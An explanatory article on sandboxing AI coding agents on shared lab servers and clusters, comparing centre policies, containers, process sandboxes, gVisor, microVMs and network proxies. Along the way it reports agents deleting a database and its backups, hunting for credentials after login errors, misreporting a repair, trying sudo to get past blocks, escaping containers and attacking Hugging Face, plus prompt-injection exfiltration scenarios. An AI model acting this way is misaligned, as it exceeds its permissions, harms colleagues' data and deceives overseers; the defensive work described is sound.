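Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users accountable for everything their agents do, exactly as if they had typed the commands themselves. This gives Ana a reason to be careful and settles who is to blame, but it doesn't restore Ben's measurements. Aalto's policy is much the same, and it adds that Aalto has no officially approved way to use agents on its systems. Aalto asks users to watch their sessions and ideally to run only one agent. Its administrators will stop agents without notice if a login node becomes unstable.

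The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans any workflow in which an agent keeps acting without human approval until it reaches a goal. Its first example is an agent that repeatedly changes code, runs it and looks at the result. The test-fixing agent from earlier sections works this way, so leaving it unattended would break the policy, which makes no exception for containers. Instructions in a prompt don't count as human oversight, but an agent may still run commands that the user has reviewed and approved.

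Arizona's rule protects against overload and deletion better than a container would, as long as users keep reading what they approve. But it also removes most of what makes an agent useful for long jobs. The University of Utah has similar rules, but also restricts which software people can use. Utah CHPC's *Coding Agents*, updated in May 2026, allows only approved agents, tells users to load the centre's own versions, and asks them not to approve commands that could reach other people's data.

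Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, is mainly concerned with where data goes. It bans any AI tool on its cluster that sends prompts, data or even usage statistics to outside servers. The ban covers Claude Code and similar editor extensions when the editor is connected to the cluster, because the extensions then run there. Researchers can use models that run entirely on the cluster without outside connections. For automated work, Fred Hutch wants AI tools to write a workflow file for a person to review, rather than submit or manage jobs directly.

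Of these approaches, only this one reliably stops a colleague's data from reaching an outside model provider. Permission prompts depend on Ana noticing that a file is Ben's, and a container with a connection to the model sends out whatever the agent reads. Other centres restrict which data an agent can handle instead of restricting its connection. Utah bans outside AI tools from its protected systems. At the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* allows cloud-based agents to handle only public or made-up data unless the user's school has a contract that covers more.

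The centres also disagree about where an agent should run. The Kempner Institute tells users never to run one on a login node, and Stanford's *AI coding agents* recommends against it. NERSC allows it for light work, and Aalto has set up a separate login node for coding tools. A separate node seems a sensible compromise, because an agent that overloads it mainly disturbs other people running agents.

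### Which of these harms a container limits

A container is one way to have the kernel limit the agent to the task Ana had in mind. If she mounts only her own project, the agent can't read or delete anything in the second project from Li's example, even if her account has permission to.

| Harm to colleagues | Effect of a container | Other control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading their files | Blocks it for directories that aren't mounted | Narrow group permissions |
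| Leaking shared keys | Keeps out keys stored elsewhere in the account | A credential proxy for keys the agent has to use |
| Deleting shared files | Blocks it for unmounted and read-only directories | Backups, for anything the agent can write to |
| Filling the shared disk | None in a writable mount | Disk quotas |
| Overloading a login node or lab server | Caps memory and processor use, if someone sets the limits | Limits for each user, set by an administrator |
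| Flooding the scheduler | None if the agent can submit jobs | Limits on jobs and queries |
| Slowing the file system | Confines searches to the mounted directories | Few good options yet |

The protection in the first three rows depends entirely on the mounts. The *Configuration* documentation for agent-sandbox, a sandboxing tool for clusters, advises mounting a single user's directory and any reference data the task needs. Mounting the whole lab's storage is easier, but it exposes everything the lab keeps there. Some clusters mount directories by default. According to Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations*, containers on Purdue's clusters include the user's home, temporary and project directories, all writable.

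A container hides colleagues' programs from Ana's agent, but colleagues on the host may still be able to list the agent's commands, including any keys in them, because the host's kernel runs those commands. Keys therefore shouldn't appear in commands, even inside a container.

If the agent can reach the scheduler, it can submit jobs that run outside the container's limits. Each job starts on another machine with all of Ana's permissions, unless the job itself starts a container. Only the scheduler can limit these jobs. A time limit on each job doesn't stop an agent from submitting a new one whenever the last one fails, and Purdue RCAC warns that a loop like this can use up a group's computing allowance within hours. The lab needs a cap on the number of jobs or on their total hours.

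File searches are harder to limit. Storage systems can restrict how much space a user fills, but Zheng and colleagues say these systems offer little control over how many metadata requests a user makes. A limit low enough to stop a runaway search could also slow a legitimate job running on many machines.

Files that an agent deletes from a writable directory can be recovered only from a copy that the agent can't reach. Shared storage often has no such copy. Aalto doesn't back up its scratch storage, where users keep working data, and LUMI backs up none of its file systems. People can cause the same loss. In June 2025, Harvard staff accidentally deleted new data from 54 lab directories through an error in a file synchronisation command, and FAS Research Computing's *holylabs* (2025) reports that they couldn't recover it.

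A backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it. In April 2026, an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted the company's main database and its backups with a single request to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. An agent could also destroy a backup in a second folder on the lab server if Ana's account can write to it, or one in an online code repository if the agent has her login and can overwrite the repository's history.

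It is better not to give the agent write access to shared data. NERSC advises copying the files that need changes to a fresh directory. For an agent that runs without approval prompts, it also advises mounting the shared data read-only in a container with no network access. Ana can then check the results and copy them back to `/data/proteins` herself.

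## Which containers work on a shared lab machine?

As before, Ana is honest, and the danger is that her agent makes a mistake or follows someone else's instructions. A tool that contains the agent shouldn't give her account more power over Ben's files than it already has. Ordinary Docker fails this test. Rootless Docker and Apptainer, a container program common on research clusters, both pass, but Apptainer by default lets the agent see most of what Ana can see. Process sandboxes such as Bubblewrap also pass, and they can hide about as much from the agent as a container does.

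### Why access to Docker amounts to administrator access

Ana's `docker` command sends a request to a background service, which normally runs as the administrator and starts the container for her. The service will share any directory on the machine with a container, including directories that Ana's own account can't open. Docker therefore warns that members of the `docker` group, who can use the service without `sudo`, have the powers of an administrator.

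Suppose the lab's administrator adds Ana to this group so that she can protect Ben by running her agent in a container. Every program in her login session now has access to the service, including any agent that she starts outside a container. Those programs can reach even a folder that Ben has closed to everyone but himself, so he is more exposed than he was before Ana joined the group.

Docker also describes how to require a password to use the service. Fewer programs then have access, but those that do can still do just as much. Everyone shares the same password, so it doesn't show who did what. Docker says this arrangement best suits a single-user workstation and shouldn't be relied on to contain untrusted code.

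An administrator could instead keep users out of the docker group and give them a command that starts one fixed kind of container. The command would have to check everything users pass to it. Docker gives similar advice for web servers that create containers on request, because a malicious user could otherwise choose the container's settings. Few labs have someone to write and maintain such a command, so rootless mode is usually easier.

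### What rootless containers change

In rootless mode, Ana runs her own copy of the Docker service under her own account. A user namespace lets a program appear to be the administrator inside the container while it has only ordinary rights outside. An older option maps the container's administrator to an ordinary account, but the service itself still runs as the real administrator, according to Docker's *Rootless mode*.

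If Ana asks her own service to share Ben's private folder, the kernel denies access, just as it would if she tried to open the folder directly. Rootless mode doesn't protect anything that Ana can open herself, so if she mounts her whole home directory, the agent can read her keys.

The administrator has to install two helper programs and reserve at least 65,536 extra user IDs per person for Docker to use for the accounts inside containers. It also makes sense to turn off the system-wide service, because if it stays on and Ana stays in the `docker` group, her account keeps its administrator powers, whichever service she uses for the agent.

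Resource limits need more care in rootless Docker than in ordinary Docker. According to Docker's *Tips*, rootless mode ignores `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` unless the machine uses systemd and version 2 of control groups (cgroups). Even then, ordinary users can typically limit only memory and the number of processes. An agent started with `--cpus 4` could therefore use every processor on the server and slow down Ben's simulation. An administrator can let users limit processors too with a small change to the systemd settings. If `docker info` shows `none` as the cgroup driver, the machine isn't using both systemd and cgroups version 2, so none of the limits work.

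Storage is another common problem because rootless Docker keeps its images in the user's home directory, which in many labs is on a network file system (NFS). Docker's *Troubleshooting* says Docker doesn't support storing its data on NFS, so each user needs some local disk space. Rootless containers also have slower networking by default and can't use AppArmor, a Linux system that further restricts programs.

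### What Apptainer shares by default

Apptainer, formerly called Singularity, has no background service. A container runs as an ordinary process under Ana's account, with the same file permissions she has outside it. Older versions used a setuid program, which runs with its owner's rights (here the administrator's) no matter who starts it. *Apptainer Without Setuid*, a conference paper from the physics laboratory Fermilab, explains that Apptainer stopped using one by default in version 1.1.0. Unlike other rootless systems, Apptainer doesn't need the extra user IDs.

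This design suits clusters because the job itself starts the Apptainer container, so the scheduler can apply the job's limits to it. With Docker, a background service starts the container, and according to Apptainer, such a service is hard to coordinate with a scheduler.

Apptainer is designed to let researchers run the same software on different machines while using their own data, graphics processors and fast network connections. Its documentation calls this "integration over isolation". According to Apptainer's *Bind Paths and Mounts*, a container normally has access to the user's home directory, the current directory, `/tmp`, `/var/tmp`, and the host's devices and information about running processes. An administrator can add other directories, or every file system on the machine.

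The container also shares the host's network and inherits variables from the user's shell, which often include API keys. In a default Apptainer container, Ana's agent could read her SSH keys and delete her other projects. If the administrator mounts the lab's storage in every container, the agent could delete Ben's measurements too.

Apptainer prevents programs in the container from gaining administrator rights, even through `sudo`. That protects the machine, but an agent doesn't need those rights to delete files that Ana can delete.

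| | Ordinary Docker | Rootless Docker | Apptainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the container | A service running as administrator | A service running as Ana | Ana |
| Directories Ana can share | Any on the machine | Those her account can open | Those her account can open |
| Home directory visible by default | No | No | Yes |
| Host's network shared directly by default | No | No | Yes |

### Settings that make Apptainer a boundary

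Ana can reverse most of these defaults when she starts the container:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--containall` | Replaces the home and temporary directories with empty ones in memory, and separates processes, shared memory and environment variables |
| `--cleanenv` | Removes the variables inherited from Ana's shell |
| `--no-mount cwd,hostfs,bind-paths` | Leaves out the current directory and the mounts that the administrator added |
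| `--bind source:destination:ro` | Makes one directory visible and read-only |
| `--net --network none` | Removes the outside network connection |
| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | Limit memory, processors and the number of processes |

The `:ro` is easy to forget, and without it the directory is writable. Ana also has to exclude both her home directory and the current directory. Apptainer's `--no-home` option leaves out the home directory, but if she starts the container from a folder inside her home directory, that folder can still appear.

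As of August 2026, Apptainer's option list says that `--containall` separates processes and shared memory and filters environment variables. Two guides disagree. SciTeX's *Container Isolation in sac*, which documents a tool for running agents in Apptainer, says the option doesn't separate processes or shared memory, and agent-sandbox's *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers* says it doesn't filter environment variables. Adding `--cleanenv` has no downside, and Ana can run `env` and `ps aux` in the container to see what her installed version does.

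The network setting is the hardest to use, because an agent has to reach its model. SciTeX's tool uses `--containall` and `--cleanenv` by default, but it still shares the host's network so that its agents can contact each other and their tool servers. SciTeX lists the shared network as a known limitation. On a lab server, sharing the network means an agent can also contact programs that colleagues run there, such as a notebook server or a test database. A colleague may have left a database without a password, thinking only local programs could reach it. It is safer to remove the network and give the agent a single route to its model through a proxy.

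SciTeX also describes an agent that got confused by a partial mount. The project's Python environment linked to a Python program elsewhere on the host, which didn't exist in the container. The agent decided Python was missing and repaired it inside the container, but believed it had repaired the host. No damage followed, but the agent's report would have been wrong. SciTeX now recommends mounting only the source code and leaving out such environments.

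These settings are voluntary. When Apptainer runs without setuid, an administrator can't enforce restrictions on containers, because users can install a copy with their own configuration. That is acceptable when Ana wants to limit her own agent, but Ben has to trust her to use the right command every time. A lab should therefore put the command in a shared script. Aalto Scientific Computing points its users to a ready-made tool that runs AI agents in an Apptainer container with restricted access.

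### Bubblewrap, Firejail and Landlock

Ana may not need an image if the right software is already on the server. Bubblewrap, Firejail and Landlock restrict programs that use the host's own software. Bubblewrap and Firejail are separate programs, while Landlock is part of the Linux kernel. This comparison describes them as the cluster tool agent-sandbox sets them up:

| | Bubblewrap | Firejail | Landlock |
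|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Files outside the chosen directories, and other processes | The same | Nothing, but it refuses access to files outside the chosen directories |
| Rights it needs | Permission for ordinary users to create user namespaces | A setuid program that an administrator installs | None, on Linux 5.13 or later |
| What it leaves visible | The network and some local services | The network and some local services | The network, local services, other processes and the shared `/tmp` |

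Bubblewrap hides `~/.ssh` from the agent, while Landlock returns an error when the agent tries to read the keys. Both protect the contents, so the limitation in the last row of the table matters more. Landlock can't restrict connections to certain services on the same machine, which is why agent-sandbox's developers don't consider it a full sandbox.

Ubuntu 24.04 and later block the namespaces that Bubblewrap needs until an administrator adds a profile that permits them. Adding the profile takes little effort, according to agent-sandbox's *Admin Hardening Options*, so it is worth requesting even though Landlock can be used without an administrator's help.

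Firejail works without a profile on those versions of Ubuntu, but its setuid program adds a risk for everyone on the machine, even people who never run an agent. agent-sandbox's developers count 18 published flaws in Firejail, 12 of which could give a local user administrator rights. They count four in Bubblewrap, none since 2020 and none that gave administrator rights. This comparison somewhat understates Bubblewrap's risk because it leaves out flaws in the kernel's namespaces, on which Bubblewrap depends. According to Apptainer's documentation, researchers have announced more flaws in those namespaces than in Apptainer itself. Even so, Bubblewrap looks like the better choice where it is available.

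### agent-sandbox and its stated limits

agent-sandbox starts an agent with an almost empty home directory and makes only the project and the agent's own settings writable. It removes environment variables whose names suggest a key or token. It also hides the list of other users, which on a cluster can reveal everyone's name and group.

The developers rate the protection themselves. "Hard" generally means that the kernel enforces the limit:

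| Harm | With Bubblewrap or Firejail | With Landlock |
|---|---|---|
| Reading SSH keys or other users' data | Hard | Hard |
| Writing to other projects | Hard | Hard |
| Getting out through local services | Partial | None |
| Reaching processes outside the sandbox | Hard | None |
| Submitting jobs without the sandbox | Hard | None |
| Changing the sandbox's own scripts | Hard | None |

These ratings come from agent-sandbox's *Security Policy*, which also says the sandbox "is not a security product and comes with no guarantees". Some look too generous given the project's other statements. The table rates Landlock "Hard" for protecting SSH keys, but the same document says an agent could still obtain them through a local service unless an administrator has disabled it. The project's comparison with Apptainer calls the protection for submitted jobs a "soft boundary", although the table rates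 it "Hard".

agent-sandbox tries Bubblewrap first, then Firejail, then Landlock. On a recent Ubuntu server without the extra profile or Firejail, Ana could therefore get the weakest of the three without having chosen it. She can prevent this by naming the one she wants with `--backend`.

By default the network is open, so an agent can send anything it can read to any website. Version 0.10.1 added an optional filter that replaces the direct connection with a proxy. The proxy blocks internal networks and certain other destinations but allows the rest of the web, so that agents can read papers and install packages. This protects the cluster's internal services, but an agent can still upload the lab's data to a public site. Preventing such uploads would require restricting the agent to a short allowlist of sites.

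There are no computing limits by default either, so an agent can use all the memory and processors it can get, or fill the disk that holds the project. Its settings directory is writable and shared between projects, so an agent working on one project can read another's saved sessions. This could matter more than the network for Ana, who belongs to two projects with different members. Filtering variables by name can also miss a password stored under an unusual name.

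The sandbox also adds a note to the agent's instructions that the agent is in a sandbox and should treat any request to get out as prompt injection. The developers don't count this note as part of the boundary. They say that without it, agents tend to treat a blocked file as a problem to fix, for example by trying `sudo` or installing a package.

### A separate account for the agent

Like the Apptainer settings, agent-sandbox protects Ben only when Ana uses it. Its developers suggest that an administrator could also create a second account for the agent, such as `ana_ai`. Ordinary Unix permissions would then keep the agent out of Ana's private files, even if she forgot to start the sandbox. The lab could give all its agent accounts read-only access to shared data.

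The separate account also makes some of the missing controls possible. The scheduler can limit the agent without limiting Ana, and the developers' example allows the agent 10 running jobs, 20 submitted jobs, 64 processors and two graphics processors. A firewall can apply different rules to the agent, and the system's logs can show which files the agent opened, which is impossible when it shares Ana's account.

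The administrator has to create the accounts, groups and limits, which is a lot of work but probably worthwhile for a lab where several people run agents every day. The agent still needs a container or sandbox to keep a session for one project out of another, because `ana_ai` may have write access to both.

### Jobs that leave the container

A job that Ana's agent submits from inside a container runs with all of her permissions, because the scheduler starts it on another machine without the container's restrictions.

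agent-sandbox handles this with a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. agent-sandbox's *Architecture* describes what happens when the agent submits a job:

1. The agent runs `sbatch`, the usual command for submitting a job to Slurm, a common scheduler. Inside the sandbox, this is a stand-in that passes the request to the proxy. The real commands and the scheduler's credentials are outside.
2. The proxy checks that the job starts in the project's directory and uses only options from a list of about 40.
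3. It changes the job so that its commands run in the same kind of sandbox, then submits it.
4. The scheduler starts the job on a compute node, where the sandbox applies the file limits again.

By default, the proxy also lets the agent see and cancel only jobs submitted from sandboxes for the same project, so the agent can't cancel Ana's other jobs. The proxy logs requests, which would help Ana work out why her group's computing hours had disappeared. It doesn't support some features, such as interactive sessions on a compute node.

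This only works if the agent can't reach the scheduler directly. The developers say Landlock can't guarantee that, so they recommend Bubblewrap or Firejail on any cluster where job limits matter. The documentation doesn't describe a cap on the number of jobs, so the lab still needs to set one in the scheduler.

It is simpler to give the agent no access to the scheduler. The agent writes the analysis, and Ana submits it with a job script that starts the container with the right limits. She should keep that script outside the directories the agent can change. Submitting jobs by hand is slower when the agent needs to try many versions, but the delay hardly matters for a few long jobs a day.

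### A lab server with a shared dataset

Suppose the lab has a server without a scheduler. Ana wants her agent to find out why her analysis of Ben's measurements crashes. The measurements are in `/data/proteins/run42`, and she has made a fresh copy of her code in `/scratch/ana/crash-fix`. Her image, `agent.sif`, contains the agent and the Python packages. She starts it with:

```
apptainer exec --containall --cleanenv \
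  --no-mount cwd,hostfs,bind-paths \
  --bind /data/proteins/run42:/data:ro \
  --bind /scratch/ana/crash-fix:/work --cwd /work \
  --bind "$XDG_RUNTIME_DIR/model-proxy:/proxy:ro" \
  --net --network none \
  --memory 16G --cpus 4 --pids-limit 500 \
  agent.sif start-agent
```

The agent can read Ben's measurements in `/data` but can't change or delete them, and it can't see the rest of `/data/proteins`. Ana's group permissions still work inside the container, so she doesn't have to give more people access to the files. But the agent can still send whatever it reads to the model provider, so she needs Ben's agreement first.

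**Project.** Only the copy of the code is writable. Ana would lose a few minutes to a bad edit or deletion there. But the copy is on the shared disk, so a runaway log file could fill it for everyone unless the administrator has set a quota.

**Home directory and keys.** The agent gets an empty home directory in memory. The model key stays with the credential proxy, which Ana runs on the host. The agent reaches the proxy through a socket in the folder `model-proxy`. Ana keeps that folder in her private runtime directory, which other ordinary users can't open, so Ben's programs can't use her model account through the socket. The script `start-agent` connects the agent to the socket and then starts the agent.

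**Computing limits.** On a server with 32 processors and 128 GB of memory, the agent can use 4 processors and 16 GB. These limits depend on how the administrator has set up control groups, as with rootless Docker. Ana can test the memory limit safely by starting the container once with `--memory 200M` and running a small program that asks for 400 MB. If the program succeeds, the limit isn't working, and she should ask the administrator for a limit on her whole account before leaving an agent unattended.

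When the session ends, the home and temporary directories disappear because they exist only in memory. The corrected code and any results remain in `/scratch/ana/crash-fix`, which is on disk. Ana reads the changes and copies the ones she wants into her project. If the in-memory directories are too small, she can use `--workdir` to put them on disk, but then she has to delete them herself.

If the dataset consists of a million small files, Ana can pack it into a single read-only file in SquashFS format and mount that instead:

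`--bind run42.squashfs:/data:image-src=/`

According to Apptainer's documentation, a container running from one of its own images, which use this format, looks up file names locally instead of through the network file system. The same should apply to a packed dataset, so an agent that searches all of it would put much less load on the lab's shared storage. The packed file is a snapshot, so it takes extra space and doesn't include anything Ben adds later.

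## When is a container that shares the host's kernel too weak?

An ordinary container is too weak when someone hostile may have written the code inside it and an escape would reach something valuable. The limits in the earlier examples, such as read-only papers and no network access, hold only while the host's kernel enforces them. Podala Narasimha notes that one kernel flaw is enough for an escape. A program that uses such a flaw to become administrator of the host can read every file there, enter the other containers and take the keys from the credential proxy.

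The same container can therefore be strong enough on one machine and too weak on another. If Ana runs a stranger's repository on a rented cloud machine that holds nothing else, an attacker who escapes the container finds an almost empty computer. On the lab server, the same escape would expose Ben's measurements and the login keys users store there.

### A kernel flaw from 2026

CVE-2026-31431 is a flaw in the Linux kernel that can let an ordinary program gain administrator rights or get around a container's limits. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) warned about it on 30 April. A day later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue entry, which GCVE reproduces, gave 15 May as the deadline for fixing it.

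According to the Canadian alert, organisations should check machines that have local users, host containers or run untrusted code. A lab server where people run agents fits all three descriptions. Even after the update is installed, the old kernel keeps running until the machine restarts, and labs tend to put off restarts when someone has a month-long simulation running.

Between 30 April and 14 May 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced CVE-2026-31431 and five other Linux kernel flaws that affected containers on its Kubernetes service. Google's default filter on system calls protected against some of them, but not against CVE-2026-31431. None of the six affected GKE Sandbox, which runs containers under gVisor. Google therefore advises customers to use GKE Sandbox and not to rely on ordinary containers as a security boundary. Google has an interest in recommending its own product,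 but the bulletins list the configurations each flaw put at risk.

The bulletins also show how long a careful administrator can remain exposed. Google listed the first repaired versions for CVE-2026-31431 within four days. For another of the six vulnerabilities, Google took two months to list repaired versions for machines running Ubuntu.

A redirected agent might try to escape without help from an attacker's program. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that advanced models can often break out of containers to which the researchers had added known weaknesses. The paper also cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unneeded network access and other privileges. That is sensible for strangers' code, but more than most people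 need for an agent working on their own project.

### One file request under three kinds of isolation

Suppose a paper's experiment asks to open a file called `images.csv`.

When a stranger's program opens a file in an ordinary container, the request goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel looks up the file among the container's mounts, checks the permissions and returns a number that the program uses to read the file. The kernel accepts hundreds of kinds of request, and an attacker needs only one that it handles wrongly.

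gVisor puts a program called the Sentry in between. The Sentry does much of the work of a Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary program, and each container has its own. It receives the request and passes the file access to a helper called the Gofer. The host's kernel still reads the disk, but for gVisor, not for the experiment. An attacker would have to take over gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), most of gVisor's kernel interface is written in Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

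In a microVM, the experiment sends its request to a separate Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. If the file is on the microVM's virtual disk, the guest kernel finds it and requests the blocks of data that hold it. Software on the host supplies those blocks but never handles the experiment's own request. An attacker who exploits the guest kernel controls the microVM, but to reach the host they still need a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the devices it imitates.

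Anthropic warns that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the emulated devices. Neither gVisor nor a microVM protects files that the user mounts as writable.

### What the stronger boundaries cost

Anthropic gives these figures for gVisor:

| Type of work | Slowdown | Work that normally takes one minute |
|---|---|---|
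| Calculation | Almost none | About 1 minute |
| Simple system calls | About 2 times | About 2 minutes |
| Opening and closing many files | Up to 10–200 times | Up to 10 minutes in milder cases, or over 3 hours in the worst |

The slowdown in the last row applies only to opening files, and few jobs do nothing else. Suppose an experiment normally spends 59 minutes calculating and one minute opening files. It would take 69 minutes if opening files took 10 times as long, and over four hours if it took 200 times as long. Installing packages, searching a large project and loading a dataset of small images are the tasks most likely to be affected. Anthropic doesn't say how it measured these figures, so anyone planning a long run should time a short one first.

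Some programs may also fail under gVisor because it doesn't reproduce every detail of Linux. Wang and Zheng mention build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. They developed a competing sandbox, but the problem is plausible, and it would affect old research code in particular.

Firecracker, Amazon's software for running microVMs, starts one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory overhead for each, according to Anthropic. If the conference organiser gave each of the 200 submitted papers its own microVM, starting them one after another would take about 25 seconds. Running them all at once would add less than 1,000 MiB of overhead, though each would also need memory for its guest kernel and programs.

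*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One of its machines can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The paper confirms that microVMs use more memory and start more slowly than containers, but this doesn't explain the whole fourfold difference, because the two run different kinds of task.

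*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) provides independent measurements of a different drawback, how much programs slow each other down. The researchers ran one program for 80 minutes and added a memory-intensive program every ten minutes until there were seven. Under gVisor, the original program was slower from the start, because gVisor adds a second layer of memory management. It slowed further as the others were added, and so did the same program in an ordinary container. Under Firecracker, the other programs made no difference, because the microVM had already claimed its memory from the host. On a shared server, running both Ana's agent and Ben's simulation in microVMs would help keep the agent from slowing the simulation.

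The drawback of a virtual machine is that it may hold memory it no longer needs. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code's memory use rose and fell sharply during programming tasks. Virtual machines often manage memory in 2 MB blocks for speed, which in these recordings wasted an average of 23.3% compared with the usual 4 KB blocks.

The cloud machines that many researchers rent are usually virtual machines already. Running a microVM inside one is called nested virtualisation, and it is slower because the cloud provider's hypervisor has to handle many operations for the inner one. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which nesting cut the throughput of programs that read and write a lot of data by a factor of up to 4.3 and increased start-up time by 114%. gVisor also runs more slowly there, but it doesn't need the processor's virtualisation features. Someone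 who occasionally runs a stranger's code can avoid the problem by renting a machine for that job, using an ordinary container on it and deleting the machine afterwards. The machine shouldn't have any cloud permissions, because an escaped program could use them.

On a Mac, Linux containers already run inside a virtual machine because they need a Linux kernel, but they usually share that virtual machine's kernel with each other. Several newer tools give an agent its own microVM, but not all of them let it work normally. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes on 23 tests of what an agent could do inside. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. SideKernel's developers also designed the benchmark, which may have favoured their own tool.

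gVisor is often the easiest upgrade because it works with existing Docker images. Once an administrator has installed it, the user adds `--runtime=runsc` to the command that starts the container and keeps the same mounts and network settings. It suits long calculations on an ordinary processor. For an installation that opens tens of thousands of small files, a microVM is probably faster, unless the host is itself a rented virtual machine.

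### Anthropic's servers and the user's desktop

Anthropic has used both kinds of boundary, in products that protect different things.

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and each session has its own temporary files. Anthropic says the container is there to protect the company's own systems and to protect users from one another. An ordinary container is weakest in this situation, because anyone can open an account and ask Claude to run code on machines that serve other customers. The drawback of this setup is that Claude can't open files on the user's computer or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

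Cowork has to protect the user's own computer from the agent. Its first version used a virtual machine, built on Apple's virtualisation software on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user chose and the `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. Users can make the chosen folder read-only or writable, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

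Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two work outside the guest kernel and would still hold if the agent became administrator inside the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest kernel, so Anthropic kept them simple.

Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable, unlike its own allowlist proxy. This is a company's account of its own products, and there may be unreported flaws. It is still a good reason for a lab to use gVisor or an established hypervisor instead of writing its own sandbox, and to spend its time checking the proxy and the mounts.

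Other companies also choose their isolation based on who shares the machine. *Tide* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and the hosting service E2B give each agent a microVM because agents from many customers share a host. DeepSeek, whose sandboxes serve its own research, uses ordinary containers for most programming tasks and Firecracker for security-sensitive ones.

### Why graphics processors weaken the boundary

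The experiment that Ana wants to reproduce may need a graphics processor. An ordinary container reaches one through special device files and the manufacturer's libraries. When the experiment starts a calculation, the libraries send requests through those files to the graphics driver, which runs in the host's kernel. Mounting files read-only or cutting off the network doesn't restrict these requests, so a serious flaw in the driver could let the experiment escape the container even if the rest of the kernel is up to date.

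gVisor doesn't remove this risk if it passes the requests on to the host's driver. Reserving a processor for one container, as DeepSeek does for tasks where speed matters, doesn't remove it either, because the container still uses that driver.

The user also has to trust the tools that connect devices to a container. In June 2026, Google Cloud announced flaws in containerd, the program that starts containers on its Kubernetes service. One flaw involved the Container Device Interface, a standard way to give containers access to hardware, and could let an attacker add devices and host directories to a container. Google Cloud notes that containerd processes these additions on the host before it starts gVisor, so gVisor can't check them. An attacker needed permission to create containers, which an agent inside a container normally doesn't have. Updating the driver and these tools is as important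 as updating the kernel.

The experiment can't move to Firecracker, which leaves out support for graphics processors to save memory and start faster, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). An administrator can instead assign a whole graphics card to a full virtual machine, so that the driver runs in the guest kernel. Nobody else can use the card while it is assigned, which is a real drawback in a lab that has only one or two.

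Ana could also install the packages in a microVM and use the graphics card only to run the experiment. This keeps installers and build scripts away from the driver, but the experiment's own code can still reach it. If she has reason to distrust that code, she should run it on a machine with a graphics card but no valuable data, or not run it.

### A stronger kernel boundary doesn't fix the network

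In a test published in July 2026, the software company Red Hat compared two kinds of protection for a coding agent. Kata Containers gave the agent a virtual machine with its own kernel but did not filter its network traffic. NVIDIA's OpenShell used the host's kernel but sent all the agent's traffic through a proxy with an allowlist. A third copy of the agent had both. Red Hat then ran a command that sent secrets to an outside server, and separately ran an attack using CVE-2026-31431:

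| Attack | Kata Containers only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an outside server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Attacking the host's kernel | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the platform it ran the test on, and two attacks are little evidence of how often either kind would succeed. But the results are what one would expect from the designs. A virtual machine handles a password upload like any other network traffic.

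If the conference organiser moved the container, with its two keys and unrestricted outbound network access, into a microVM, an injected instruction could still make the agent send out both keys and all 200 papers. In Cowork, a user's files left through an address on the allowlist while the virtual machine remained intact. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out through a service they were permitted to use and attacked Hugging Face.

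When Ana uses both kinds of protection, it matters where the proxy runs. Red Hat ran OpenShell, including its proxy, inside the virtual machine. Code that took over the guest kernel could turn off a proxy there and then use whatever network connection the virtual machine had. Anthropic describes a safer arrangement for Firecracker, in which the proxy stays on the host, as it does with the hardened container. Even hostile code that controls the whole microVM can then reach the outside only through a virtual socket to that proxy.

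## Is a container worth its cost over approval prompts and lighter sandboxes?

A session container is usually worth the trouble when an agent works unattended or runs strangers' code. For someone who watches an agent edit their own project, a classifier and a process sandbox often give most of the protection with much less work.

Suppose the agent fixing a failing test finds that the test can't log in to its database. Without being asked, it searches the user's home directory, finds a login for the company's live database and writes a script that rebuilds the tables there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents in which one agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

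| Arrangement | What could stop the script | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves each action | The user, who sees `python reset_db.py` and has to guess what it does | None |
| A classifier approves actions | A second model, which may block the search for logins or the script | None |
| Process sandbox for shell commands | The network limit, though the script can read the login | Minimal to low |
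| Session container | The login isn't there, and a network limit may also apply | Medium to high |

The last two effort ratings come from Anthropic. The third row assumes the default settings of Claude Code's built-in sandbox. Most people now start with the classifier in the second row, because auto mode, which uses one, has been Claude Code's starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

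### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change, shell command and network request. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users were paying less attention to the prompts. Its records showed that users approved about 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%.

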